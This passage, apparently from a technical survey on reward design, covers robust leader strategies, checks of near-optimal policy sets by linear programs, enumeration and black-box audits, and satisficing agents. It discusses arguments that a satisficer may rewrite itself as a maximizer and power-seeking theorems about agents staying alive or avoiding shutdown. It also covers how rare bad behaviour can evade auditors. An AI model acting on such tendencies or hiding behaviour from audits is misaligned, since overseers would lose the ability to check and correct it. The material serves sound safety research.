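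The leader can also learn a robust strategy without knowing the payoffs in advance. It tries every pair of actions until each estimated payoff is within ε of the truth, then solves the estimated game with a tolerance of δ + 2ε. It adds 2ε for the same reason that the earlier tolerance rule doubles the reward error. The leader's payoff is then at least the robust payoff at tolerance δ + 4ε, minus 2ε. If δ is below Γ, the loss from estimation error shrinks as the estimates improve. If δ is at or above Γ, then for any number of samples there is a game in which every learning method has at least a one-in-three chance of losing half the payoff scale.

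### Several agents and larger problems

A leader with several followers must also consider that they may settle on any of several equilibria. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, give an example with two followers whose gains are the leader's losses. If the leader chooses its first action, the followers can settle on an equilibrium where they gain 2 each or one where they gain 3 each. If it chooses its second, they can gain either 1 each or 100 each. An optimistic leader chooses the second action and expects to lose 2, but both followers prefer 100, so it loses 200. A robust leader chooses the first action and loses at most 6.

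Their second example shows that even an arbitrarily small tolerance can matter. Two followers choose numbers from zero upwards, and their only exact equilibrium is for both to choose zero, which lets the leader earn 4. But for every positive ε, there is also an approximate equilibrium in which both choose very large numbers and neither could gain more than ε by switching. As ε approaches zero, the payoff the leader can guarantee stays at or below 1. This example depends on the followers having unlimited choices. In Gan and colleagues' finite games, the robust payoff approaches the optimistic one as the tolerance shrinks, provided Γ is positive.

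Li and colleagues study the limit as ε goes to zero. *Optimization frameworks and sensitivity analysis of Stackelberg mean-field games* (2022) keeps ε fixed and treats it as the followers' distance from perfect rationality, which is closer to what a reward designer needs. According to Li and colleagues' summary of that work, the leader's value is unstable when the model changes. Their own method for continuous-time games relies partly on heuristic arguments, and they leave a complete solution to future research.

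Algorithms for larger problems are improving, but mainly for cases where the agent's best responses tie exactly. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for the pessimistic version that uses only first derivatives and doesn't fully solve the agent's problem at each step. In tests on spam filtering, where senders adapt to the filter, the pessimistic approach had advantages over the optimistic one. The method assumes that the agent's problem is convex, which training a neural network is not, and it guards only against exactly optimal responses. Bulinski and colleagues consider robustness to near-optimal responses important for almost every game whose best strategy is randomized, but say existing methods do not scale.

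### Do agents pick the worst response?

The hospital robot does not have the goal of contaminating the operating area. If its return is 0.5 below the optimum, the cause might just as well be slow driving as the shortcut, so a designer who always assumes the shortcut adds protection that may never be needed. Li and colleagues suggest that a single follower who is indifferent between several options could reasonably choose one that helps the leader. They also say that a leader who can predict the followers' choice should use that prediction instead of the worst case.

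Quantal response is the usual way to make such a prediction. The table shows the hospital's average payoffs in the contractor game under three bonuses, one chosen for a quantal contractor with τ = 0.1 and two chosen for the worst case at δ = 0.5.

| Bonus | Quantal, τ = 0.1 | Quantal, τ = 0.5 | Contractor overvalues the shortcut by 0.45 | Worst policy with an average loss of up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
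| 0.38 (best for τ = 0.1) | 4.52 | 3.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 (worst single route) | 4.47 | 3.29 | 4.50 | 0 |
| 1.58 (worst average) | 3.42 | 3.28 | 3.42 | 2.34 |

Setting the bonus at 0.50 instead of 0.38 costs the hospital only 0.05 per trip if its model is right, and saves 4.5 if the contractor consistently overvalues the shortcut. Guarding against every policy with a small average loss costs much more, about 1.1 per trip when the model is right.

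The contractor who overvalues the shortcut isn't hostile either, but a consistent error like this can produce the worst response on every trip. Quantal response, by contrast, treats errors as random noise. Rewards that leave out something important make consistent errors more dangerous, because a confused or hurried agent has no incentive to avoid the harmful option. Training may also favour some near-optimal policies over others, and a designer seldom knows in advance which ones.

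Research on security games supports both approaches. Rahman and colleagues found that replacing exact best response with quantal response made a defender's plan more robust to many kinds of error about the attacker. But they took the parameter for the attacker's rationality from work on physical security, and say that data from real cyberattacks would give it a firmer basis. Gan and colleagues defend planning for the worst case on the grounds that it requires much less knowledge of the follower, only a limit on how far the follower's response falls short of optimal.

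A designer can also let the guarantee weaken gradually. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) ranks MATCH as the best algorithm up to 2013. MATCH limits the defender's loss when the attacker deviates from its best choice, and a parameter sets how much the defender is willing to sacrifice. This approach suits late deliveries, where a small deviation by the agent should cause only a small loss. It doesn't suit a rule the robot must never break, such as staying out of the operating area, because a single entry can contaminate the area even if entering reduced the robot's return only slightly.

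## Checking the near-optimal set by bounds, enumeration and audits

A designer who has added a penalty or a margin still has to check that it works, and how much the check can prove depends on what the designer knows. A designer with a complete model of a small environment can use a linear program to prove that every near-optimal policy is acceptable. Without such a model, the designer can search for bad near-optimal policies, but failing to find any proves little. An auditor who can only question a finished agent learns about that agent but not about the others that training might have produced.

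### A linear program for small environments

The linear program over occupancy measures described earlier gives the best return J\*. A second program keeps the same flow constraints, adds the tolerance and looks for the worst behaviour that remains:

$$\max_{\mu \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\quad\text{subject to flow and}\quad \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)\ \ge\ J^*-\varepsilon.$$

Here c(s,a) is 1 for forbidden actions and 0 for others. The maximum is therefore the largest expected discounted number of forbidden actions that any near-optimal policy takes. It covers policies that randomize or depend on the past, because each has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy.

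If the maximum is within the designer's limit, every near-optimal policy meets the limit. Otherwise, the solution is the occupancy measure of a near-optimal policy that exceeds it. This counterexample is usually easy to read, because there is always a worst policy that mixes just two deterministic ones.

We can treat the hospital robot's four plans as actions in a single state. At ε = 0.5, a near-optimal policy can then take the shortcut on up to 100% of trips without a penalty and up to 1% with a penalty of 49.9 per entry, the same as under the ε/Δ bound.

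The program is more useful when the bound is hard to apply. Suppose again that a faulty door sends the robot into the operating area on 0.5% of its trips through the main corridor.

| Penalty per entry | Return of the main corridor | Largest near-optimal share of trips with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 100% |
| 49.9 | 9.75 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 9.5 | 1.0% |
| 150 | 9.25 | 0.83% |

The penalty of 49.9 now fails a 1% limit, while a penalty of 100 just meets it. The cruder calculation earlier required a penalty of 150 to guarantee that limit.

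The designer has to choose c carefully. In the example of the collapsed patient, a near-optimal robot may drive past every patient. Only one trip in 1,000 has a patient, so if c counts patients left without help per trip, its maximum is 0.1%, which looks harmless. Dividing by the share of trips with a patient gives 100%.

Discounting can also hide late violations. The designer can cancel the discount by including the step number t in the state and setting c to γ^(−t) for a first entry at step t. The maximum is then the true probability of an entry before some final step, but this multiplies the size of the state table by the number of steps.

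The result is only as accurate as the model. If the door misdirects the robot on 1% of trips instead of 0.5%, the true maximum at a penalty of 100 is 1.5%. The designer can rerun the program with the least favourable plausible values, but the program still needs a full table of states, actions and transition probabilities.

### Sets of permitted actions

Instead of computing one worst case, a designer may want to see which near-optimal choices an agent has. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, developed a way to do this for systems that advise doctors. Their non-deterministic policy Π gives a set of permitted actions for each state, and the user may pick any of them. Its value is what the user gets by always making the worst permitted choice:

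$$V^{\Pi}(s)=\min_{a\in\Pi(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\,V^{\Pi}(s')\Big].$$

One can compute the worst-case value of Π by reversing the sign of every reward, allowing only the permitted actions and solving the resulting decision process as usual. Π is near-optimal if this value is close enough to the best value in every state. Milani Fard and Pineau state the tolerance as a share of the best value, but the same reasoning works for a fixed ε.

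They define two kinds of near-optimal set. The *conservative* set considers each action separately and assumes that the user will also lose the full tolerance later on. With a fixed ε, it permits an action only if its gap is at most (1−γ)ε, which is 0.005 when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5. This set is unique. Adding any action to a *non-augmentable* set would break the tolerance. There may be several non-augmentable sets, and each contains the conservative set.

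For example, suppose the robot passes two crossings and can wait at either one to let staff through, losing 0.3 each time. At ε = 0.5, a near-optimal policy can wait once but not twice. One non-augmentable set permits waiting only at the first crossing, and another permits it only at the second. Their union permits waiting at both, which loses 0.6, more than ε allows. So no single non-augmentable set contains every near-optimal policy.

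Milani Fard and Pineau give two algorithms for finding the largest near-optimal set. One is a mixed-integer program with a 0–1 variable for each action that indicates whether the action is permitted. The other is a search that starts from the conservative set and adds actions one at a time. It abandons a branch when the set breaks the tolerance, because permitting more actions cannot raise the worst-case value. Both take exponential time in general, but the search can handle a few hundred state-action pairs.

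They applied the search to data from a trial of depression treatments with more than 4,000 patients. The model had four levels of severity, up to four treatment steps and 19 treatments, which makes 304 state-action pairs. With no tolerance, the search took 1.4 seconds and returned one treatment for each level of severity at the second step. With a tolerance of 2%, it took 119 seconds and permitted between two and four treatments at each level. The mixed-integer program could not handle a problem of this size.

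A second experiment tested whether people benefit from having a choice. Players clicked on words to move between Wikipedia pages and tried to reach pages containing a target word. For the target "marriage", players without help averaged 1.94 hits, a computer following the model's best policy averaged 1.88, and players who saw the permitted words highlighted averaged 2.63. Highlighting gave a statistically significant improvement for three of the four targets with enough data. For the fourth, "animal", the computer's policy was weak and highlighting made no clear difference.

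This is decent evidence that people can choose well among near-optimal actions when they know something the model leaves out. But the players were trying to score well, so the experiment can't show how much harm a careless choice could do. *Data-Driven Ranges of Near-Optimal Actions for Finite Markov Decision Processes* extends the approach by using simulation to find sets of near-optimal actions.

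A non-deterministic policy can reveal a possible failure in an objective but can't rule one out. Any policy that follows it is near-optimal, so if it permits a forbidden action in a state the agent can reach from its start, the designer has a strong warning that the objective may fail. If it permits none, the objective may still fail, because another non-augmentable set might permit one, and no set includes actions that a near-optimal policy can take only rarely. For example, with a penalty of 49.9, taking the shortcut loses 50, so no set permits it at ε = 0.5, but a robot that takes it on 1% of trips is still near-optimal.

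If only deterministic policies matter, a more direct test works for the stricter definition of near-optimality, which limits the shortfall from every state. The designer forces the agent to take a forbidden action in the state where it is forbidden, then finds the best policy under that restriction. Some deterministic near-optimal policy takes the forbidden action exactly when this restricted policy's value is within ε of the optimum in every state. The test requires solving one ordinary decision process for each forbidden action.

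### Listing the best policies

A designer can also list the best policies in order and inspect them. According to *K-Best Enumeration* (2014), a survey of such algorithms, people commonly generate several candidates with a simple score and then apply criteria the score leaves out. Nielsen and Kristensen did this for decision processes with a fixed number of steps in *Finding the K best policies in a finite-horizon Markov decision process* (2006).

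Dai and Goldsmith (2009), in *Finding Best k Policies*, extended the idea to processes that can return to earlier states. They were partly motivated by Mars rovers, for which the best plan may come close to breaking a safety constraint while a slightly worse plan does not. They proved that the k-th best deterministic policy differs from some better policy in exactly one state. An algorithm can therefore find the next policy by changing the action in one state of each policy it has already found.

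On a problem with 10,000 states, the new algorithm found the three best policies in about two minutes, while Dai and Goldsmith estimated that a brute-force method would take about a thousand hours. They also listed the 100 best policies for problems with up to 21,371 states, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of policies listed.

In all six test problems, the 100 best policies differed from the optimal one in fewer than 20 states. This is a drawback for safety checks because a long list may contain only trivial variations. If the main corridor has 20 pillars and the robot loses 0.001 each time it passes one on the left, there are over a million ways to drive down the corridor, all returning at least 9.98. They all rank above the shortcut, which returns 9.9.

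If the designer lists policies in order of return until the return falls below J\* − ε, the list contains every deterministic near-optimal policy, and the designer can check whether each one is acceptable. The designer still needs the linear program to check randomized policies, because mixing an acceptable policy on the list with a very bad one below the cutoff can also give a near-optimal policy.

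### Searching for different ways to score well

To avoid a list of near-duplicates, one can search for near-optimal policies that are as different from each other as possible. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, train n policies together on the problem

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}\ \text{Diversity}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_i)\ge\alpha J^*\ \text{ for every } i.$$

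The method represents each policy by its average features, such as the positions and speeds of a simulated body's joints. Diversity increases as each policy's average features get farther from those of the most similar other policy, so each policy earns an extra reward for moving away from its nearest neighbour. A weight on the task reward rises when the policy scores too low and falls once it scores well enough.

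For a simulated two-legged body rewarded for standing, DOMiNO found high-scoring policies that stand on both legs, stand on either leg, spread the legs or stamp. Someone who wanted the body to stand still would learn from these policies that the reward does not require it.

J\* is unknown, so DOMiNO trains one policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as an estimate. If this policy gets stuck on the back corridor, with a return of 9.0, then α = 0.95 sets the threshold at 8.55 instead of 9.5. The search may then report a bad policy that is not near-optimal. Such a false alarm wastes time but is less dangerous than a missed case. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) also notes that the threshold assumes a positive return. More generally, adding a constant to every reward changes which policies such a tolerance admits.

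The search can miss a bad policy because it returns only n policies, training may get stuck, or the features may not capture what matters. For example, if the robot's features record its speed and battery level but not its location, the search gains nothing by sending it through the operating area.

A designer who knows which event to worry about can replace the diversity reward with a reward for that event. The search then approximates the linear program and can use ordinary reinforcement learning instead of a table. If the search finds a near-optimal policy that enters the operating area, the objective fails, but it may miss such a policy because training wasn't good enough.

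### Auditing a trained policy from outside

An auditor often has no model of the environment and can only ask what a finished agent would do in particular situations. *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) examines how many such questions the auditor needs. It builds on the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's term for when many different models fit the same data about equally well. These models form a *Rashomon set*, and the near-optimal set is its counterpart for policies.

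Shihab and colleagues measure how varied this set is. They start with a class F of policies that the auditor might face, such as those a particular training process can produce. They scale occupancy measures to sum to 1 and compare them by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. With H = 1/(1−γ), the *occupancy Rashomon capacity* is

$$\log_2 N,$$

where N is the smallest number of balls of radius 1/H that together cover the occupancy measures of all near-optimal policies in F. A capacity of 10 bits means that it takes about a thousand balls to cover the set.

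In the main example, the environment randomly sends the agent down one of M branches, and every action earns the same reward. Each of M policies takes an unusual action on a different branch and behaves normally on the others. All M policies are optimal, and the capacity is log₂ M. For example, suppose a robot in a hospital with 1,024 rooms leaves the door open in exactly one room, and the reward ignores doors. The auditor can ask what the robot does in any room, but the answer reveals little unless that is the room where it leaves the door open.

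The general bound applies when one question can distinguish at most b of the M candidates from the normal response. After n questions, the auditor has tested at most nb candidates, and the actual policy is among them with probability at most nb/M. Otherwise the auditor has to guess among the rest, which adds 1/M to the chance of success. The auditor therefore identifies the policy with probability at most (nb + 1)/M.

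For a fixed chance of success, the number of questions must grow in proportion to M/b. With 1,024 rooms and b = 1, the auditor needs 921 questions for a 90% chance of success. Since M = 2^capacity in this example, the number of questions grows exponentially with the capacity.

These questions reveal the exact probability of every action. An auditor who sees only sampled actions needs to ask far more of them. If the robot leaves a door open half the time in normal rooms and 58% of the time in the unusual one, the auditor needs on the order of 160,000 samples to find out whether 1,024 rooms include an unusual one. Halving the difference to 4 percentage points quadruples that number.

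A large near-optimal set can be easy to audit. A 6×6 grid has 252 shortest routes between opposite corners, so its capacity is similar to that of an example with 256 branches. An auditor can learn the robot's whole route in 10 questions by asking for its move at each square along the way, because each answer rules out many routes at once. In the 256-branch example, the auditor needs 230 questions for a 90% chance of success.

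The reward in the hard example ignores the unusual behaviour. Adding a penalty would only partly solve the problem, because the robot rarely visits any given room. Suppose the penalty for leaving a door open is 100 and each trip goes to one of the 1,024 rooms at random. A robot that always leaves the door open in one room loses about 0.1 per trip on average. At ε = 0.5, it can do so in five rooms and remain near-optimal. A designer with a model would find this immediately with the linear program, but an auditor who can only ask questions would still have to check hundreds of rooms.

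Even a successful audit identifies the behaviour of only one trained policy, while the designer needs to know whether every near-optimal policy is acceptable. The next training run may produce another policy from the near-optimal set, and the auditor would then have to start again.

### Making the set smaller

Shihab and colleagues show that a designer can make auditing easier by changing the objective. The designer picks a trusted optimal policy π₀ and subtracts λ times the total variation distance between its occupancy measure and the agent's. If a policy is within α of the best under this new objective, then

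$$\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(\mu^{\pi},\mu^{\pi_0})\ \le\ \alpha-\big(J^*-J(\pi)\big)\ \le\ \alpha,$$

where both occupancy measures and returns are on the normalized scale. The distance from the trusted policy is therefore at most α/λ. In the 6×6 grid with α = 0.01, all 252 routes remain near-optimal without the extra term. At λ = 0.02 there are 16 left, at λ = 0.05 there are two, and at λ = 0.1 only the trusted route remains. An entropy bonus wouldn't achieve this, because deterministic routes all have zero entropy and would still tie.

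The trusted policy doesn't have to be exactly optimal. By the same argument, if its return is κ below the best, the distance is at most (α + κ)/λ. But someone must already have checked the policy, and the distance is hard to estimate in a large environment. The extra term also discourages harmless alternatives. If the trusted policy takes the main corridor, the robot is penalized as much for switching to the back corridor as for taking the shortcut.

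Another option is to make the training algorithm more predictable. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, call an algorithm weakly k-list replicable if, with high probability, each run returns a policy from the same list of k policies. The list may depend on the environment but not on the random data the algorithm collects. In the strong version, the whole sequence of policies tried during training must also come from a short list.

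Ordinary algorithms can fail badly at this. If an agent makes H decisions in a row and two actions are nearly tied each time, small estimation errors can produce any of 2^H policies. Zhang and colleagues avoid this with a simple rule:

1. Put the actions in a fixed order.
2. Draw a small tolerance ρ at random, once for the whole run.
3. In each state, take the first action whose estimated value is within ρ of the highest estimate.

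An estimation error can change the choice only if ρ is very close to the true gap of some action. With S states, A actions and H steps, there are at most SAH gaps, so a random ρ is unlikely to be close to any of them if the estimates are accurate. The gaps divide the possible values of ρ into at most SAH + 1 intervals, and all values in the same interval give the same policy, so the list has at most SAH + 1 policies. This assumes that the algorithm can sample any action in any state. When the agent has to explore for itself, the guarantee is weaker, with a list length of order S²AH² for the weak version and S³AH³ for the strong one. No accurate and reliable algorithm can have a list much shorter than SAH/3.

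Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on a chain of eight decisions, where one action succeeded with probability 0.52 and the other with probability 0.48. They ran each version 500 times, with 40 samples per action. Taking the highest estimate produced 168 different policies, while the rule with a tolerance of 0.03 produced 12. On a 5×5 grid, a tolerance of 0.02 reduced the number of policies from 465 to 56. The robot followed five different routes instead of 64, and two of those five accounted for at least 90% of runs.

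A short list makes an audit much easier. It can serve as Shihab and colleagues' class F, and the auditor needs at most k − 1 well-chosen questions to tell k known deterministic policies apart. But the theorem guarantees only that a list exists. To find its contents, the designer has to repeat the training, and may miss policies that appear rarely.

The list may also contain unacceptable policies. If the shortcut comes first in the robot's fixed order and ρ is 0.2, the robot will reliably take it, because the shortcut's return is only 0.1 below the best. The designer should therefore put safe actions first. If the main corridor comes first, the robot takes it whenever the corridor's estimated return is within 0.2 of the highest. This guarantee covers only this algorithm, not every near-optimal policy, so it no longer holds if someone changes how the agent is trained. The tolerance also lets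 the robot lose up to ρ at every step, or up to ρH in total.

### What works for large neural networks

Most of the exact methods need a table of states, so they can't be used directly on a language model. If the state is the text so far and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion possible states after two tokens.

A neural network can still be checked exactly if it acts in a small environment. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to copy an optimal policy for a simulated taxi. They then used a model checker, a program that computes the exact probability of an event, to compare the networks' behaviour in every situation they could reach. On the original task, 82 networks behaved identically, but some of these behaved differently when the task was made longer.

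They also combined five of the identical networks into a policy that permits any action at least one of them would take. This reduced the model from 72,064 states to 6,209. A model checker can find the best and worst behaviour that such a combined policy permits. The result covers only those five networks and their combinations, not the whole near-optimal set.

Searches for bad policies scale better because they use the same training methods as the agent. DOMiNO works with neural networks and continuous movements. For a very large model, each search could take about as much compute as another training run, and failing to find a bad policy would still not prove that none exists.

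Black-box questions also work on a model of any size, but a large model has far more situations in which unusual behaviour could go unnoticed. Shihab and colleagues' bound doesn't imply that every large network is hard to audit, since a few questions may reveal behaviour that leaves traces in many situations. But an auditor rarely knows beforehand whether the behaviour leaves such traces.

There is less evidence for list replicability in neural networks. Zhang and colleagues added their rule to several standard algorithms, including some that use neural networks, and found that a larger tolerance made scores more stable across 25 runs but lower. On one Atari game, the rule raised the score by more than 10%. The experiments measured scores, not the number of different policies, and the theorems cover only finite tables of states. The rule also needs a discrete set of actions.

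Sometimes a designer needs to model only the decisions that matter for safety. The hospital robot may use a large neural network to recognize people and steer around them, but its choice of corridor involves only a few dozen junctions, which a linear program can check exactly. The result holds only if the network follows the chosen route, so the designer has to test that separately and add any wrong turns to the model as accidents.

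## Satisficing agents: accepting any policy above a threshold

A designer who finds an unacceptable policy in the near-optimal set can repair the reward or change the agent. One old proposal is to make the agent stop searching once it finds a good enough policy, so it has no reason to take extreme actions for slightly more reward.

### Thresholds on outcomes and on expected return

The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who doubted that people can do the calculations that economic theory requires. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) replaces the usual scale of payoffs with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, separated by an aspiration level. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer above $15,000. Simon named this behaviour satisficing a year later, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*.

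Simon's 1955 rule for uncertain situations has two steps. The agent picks out a set of satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all belong to that set. This is a threshold on outcomes. Work on AI safety more often uses a threshold t on the expected return, so that the agent may choose any policy with

$$J(\pi) \ge t.$$

Suppose t = 9.5 for the hospital robot. A policy that takes the main corridor on 95% of trips and stays put on the other 5% has an expected return of 9.5, so it passes, even though some patients never get their medicines. The policy fails Simon's rule because staying put returns 0.

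A threshold on outcomes also rules out the occasional shortcuts that a penalty can still allow when the threshold is on expected return. With a penalty of 49.9 per entry, the shortcut through the operating area returns −40. A policy that takes the shortcut on 1% of trips still meets a threshold of 9.5 on expected return, but Simon's rule never permits the shortcut because it applies the threshold to each outcome.

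But Simon's rule can leave the agent with no acceptable policy. If the faulty door sends the robot into the operating area on 0.5% of its trips through the main corridor, that route returns −39.9 on average and no longer meets the threshold. The back corridor returns 9.0, which is also too low. Simon expected such cases and suggested that the aspiration level falls when satisfactory options are hard to find. If it fell to 9.0, the robot would take the back corridor.

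Neither kind of threshold helps if the reward ignores sterility, because the shortcut then returns 9.9 on every trip.

Simon's reasons for satisficing were computational. Checking that a plan meets a minimum is easier than finding the best plan, and in a linear program the minimum is just one more inequality. In two chess positions, he estimated that the next sixteen moves could go about 10²⁴ ways, but that a player looking only for a clearly good move had fewer than 100 lines to examine. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) review more than 60 years of research and conclude that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the options and probabilities are known, but can do better when the best action cannot be worked out. That is a good argument for satisficing under limited information, but it gives no reason to expect a satisficer to avoid harms that the reward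 leaves out.

### When a satisficer is safe

If the threshold t = J\* − ε, the policies a satisficer may choose are exactly the near-optimal ones. If nothing else restricts its choice, the satisficer is safe only if all of these policies are acceptable. The designer was already trying to meet this condition, so replacing a maximizer with a satisficer does not make it easier to meet.

Satisficing can even make things worse. A maximizer always takes the main corridor. Only the main corridor and the shortcut score at least 9.5, so a satisficer that chooses evenly between them takes the shortcut on half of its trips. A satisficer that accepts the first plan it finds that scores high enough might take the shortcut every time, depending on the order of its search. Simon noticed this unpredictability in chess players, who usually play the first forced mate they see. He wrote that it is very hard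 to predict which mate that will be without a theory of the order in which they examine moves.

Satisficing helps when the worst behaviour has the highest score. Suppose a sensor fault gives the robot a return of 1,000 for circling its charging station. A maximizer would circle on every trip. A satisficer that chooses with equal probability among the three plans scoring above 9.5 would circle on a third of its trips, take the shortcut on another third and deliver properly on the rest. This is an improvement, but the hospital still wouldn't accept either robot.

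With a fixed threshold, the tolerance also changes with the environment. If a new lift raised the best return to 12, a threshold of 9.5 would allow a shortfall of 2.5. If building work closed the main corridor, the shortcut would be the only plan left above 9.5. So the designer has to repeat the check whenever the best return changes.

### Could a satisficer build a maximizer?

Stuart Armstrong, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), argues that an agent capable of improving itself may not stay a satisficer. His example is an agent that values paperclips and has a target of 9. It is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten paperclips, and has no wish to turn the rest of the universe into more. The argument runs as follows:

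1. The agent accepts any action that brings its expected utility up to the threshold.
2. It can build a maximizer of the same utility function, or rewrite itself as one.
3. A maximizer achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer in the same position, because it always takes the best option and a satisficer sometimes does not.
4. So if the satisficer has any strategy that meets the threshold, creating a maximizer and leaving the task to it also meets the threshold.
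5. For an agent that can easily modify itself, this may be simpler than carrying out a complicated strategy.

Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers have found an exceptionally good way to ban this move.

The first four steps show only that a satisficer *may* create a maximizer. Readers objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change, and Armstrong agreed that a satisficer is indifferent between options that both meet the target. The fifth step makes the move likely, but only for agents that tend to find or prefer simple plans. Armstrong also allows an exception to the third step, for cases where other agents punish maximizers.

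A satisficing agent is allowed, though not required, to create a maximizer, because doing so is a policy above the threshold. If that policy is unacceptable, the objective fails the designer's requirement that every policy above the threshold be acceptable.

A commenter called BruceyB gave a case where a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximizer to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected winnings are (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets it.

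Sally's problem arises because she applies the threshold again at each decision. If she chose a complete strategy before the toss, she could plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite herself. A satisficer defined as an agent that may choose any policy with J(π) ≥ t already chooses a complete strategy in this way. Another commenter pointed out that such an agent still differs from a maximizer, because its original tie-breaking rule applies whenever several strategies meet the target.

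Other readers wanted to put the threshold inside the expectation. Armstrong's satisficer accepts any policy whose E[U] is at least 9, so it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which averages 10. An agent that values E[min(U, 9)] would reject that gamble and make 9 paperclips. Armstrong replied that this agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It might keep recounting its paperclips to become slightly more certain that it has enough.

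He also considered requiring that expected utility never fall below the threshold again. The agent could then meet the requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, since its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information.

### Do satisficers keep their options open?

The other objection applies even without self-modification. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that, for most goals, satisficers are at least as likely to stay alive and keep their options open as to do the opposite. Earlier work had proved the same for optimal agents.

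In the simplest example, a game of Pac-Man has three possible outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and eats either a cherry or an apple. The outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible goals. The satisficer chooses with equal probability among the outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

| Utility of cherry, apple, death | Outcomes that qualify | Chance of survival | Chance of death |
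|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | cherry, apple | 100% | 0% |
| 5, 10, 0 | cherry, apple | 100% | 0% |
| 10, 0, 5 | cherry, death | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 10, 5 | apple, death | 50% | 50% |
| 5, 0, 10 | cherry, death | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 5, 10 | apple, death | 50% | 50% |

For a satisficer, two of the six goals favour survival and the other four give a tie. For a maximizer, four goals favour survival and two favour death. Satisficing turns some clear preferences into ties, but both agents survive two-thirds of the time on average over the six goals, because two of the three outcomes involve surviving.

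The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes A with a larger set B that contains n copies of A. Here A is death, B is the two fruits and n = 2. If the agent is more likely to choose A under some goal, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry gives a new goal under which it is more likely to choose B, and so does swapping those of death and the apple. So at least n times as many rearrangements of a given utility function favour B as favour A.

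The proof uses only the expected utility of each option, so it also covers agents that minimize utility, agents that choose by quantal response, and agents that follow any other rule that depends only on expected utilities. It does not cover an agent that makes the same choice whatever its goal.

How worrying the theorem is depends on its assumption about the range of goals. It gives every rearrangement of the utilities equal weight, but designers do not choose goals by rearranging utilities at random. Suppose the hospital robot can either shut down when asked or carry on to any of nine rooms, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. At least nine times as many rearrangements of the reward favour carrying on as favour shutting down. But the hospital uses one particular reward, and the theorem does not determine which group that reward belongs to. If the hospital knows the reward,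 it can check directly which policies are near-optimal.

The theorem also requires symmetry, meaning that swapping outcomes must leave the agent with the same set of options, and the agent must be able to bring about the outcome it selects. Pressing random buttons in Pac-Man is very different from picking a final outcome at random and then steering towards it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. They state that their results do not prove that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

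In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad argues that several such theorems, including this one, fail to establish the claim about power-seeking on which the case for existential risk relies. For a reward designer, this theorem is most useful as a warning about goals that nobody has inspected, such as those an agent picks up in training. It shows that a threshold alone does not remove the tendency to keep options open.

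### Aiming at a target

A satisficer's threshold sets a minimum but no maximum, so it may still choose the most extreme policy available. Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators instead design agents that aim at a target and use separate safety criteria to choose among the policies that hit it. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes a version for tasks with several measured quantities. The user specifies an aspiration set, which is a convex set of acceptable values for the expected totals of these quantities. For example, the user might ask the agent to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most €1 each.

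The algorithm needs a model of the environment with finitely many states, none of which the agent can visit twice. Adding a step counter to the state ensures this for any task with a time limit. With d quantities, it works as follows:

1. Find d + 1 reference policies and compute their expected totals. These are the corners of a simplex (a line segment for one quantity, a triangle for two). The simplex has to overlap the aspiration set.
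2. In each state, pick one candidate action freely. Then pick d + 1 others, each of which moves the expected totals from the aspiration set towards a different corner.
3. Give each candidate its own aspiration set, by shifting and shrinking the current one until it fits within what the agent can achieve after that action.
4. Choose among the candidates at random, with probabilities that keep the average inside the current aspiration set. Make the probability of the freely chosen action as high as possible.
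5. After seeing the next state, shift and shrink the set again and repeat.

Each step keeps the average inside the set that the previous step required, so the expected totals for the whole task fall inside the original set. Dima and colleagues prove this for any aspiration that overlaps the simplex at the start. The preparation time is proportional to the number of possible transitions. After that, the time per step is proportional to the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of states.

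The proof guarantees that the agent meets the aspiration, but safety depends on how the agent picks the free candidate in step 2. Suppose the hospital robot aims for an expected return between 8.8 and 9.2. If the free candidate is the back corridor, the robot always takes it. If the free candidate is the shortcut, the robot can take it on 93% of trips and stay put on the rest, for an average return of 9.2.

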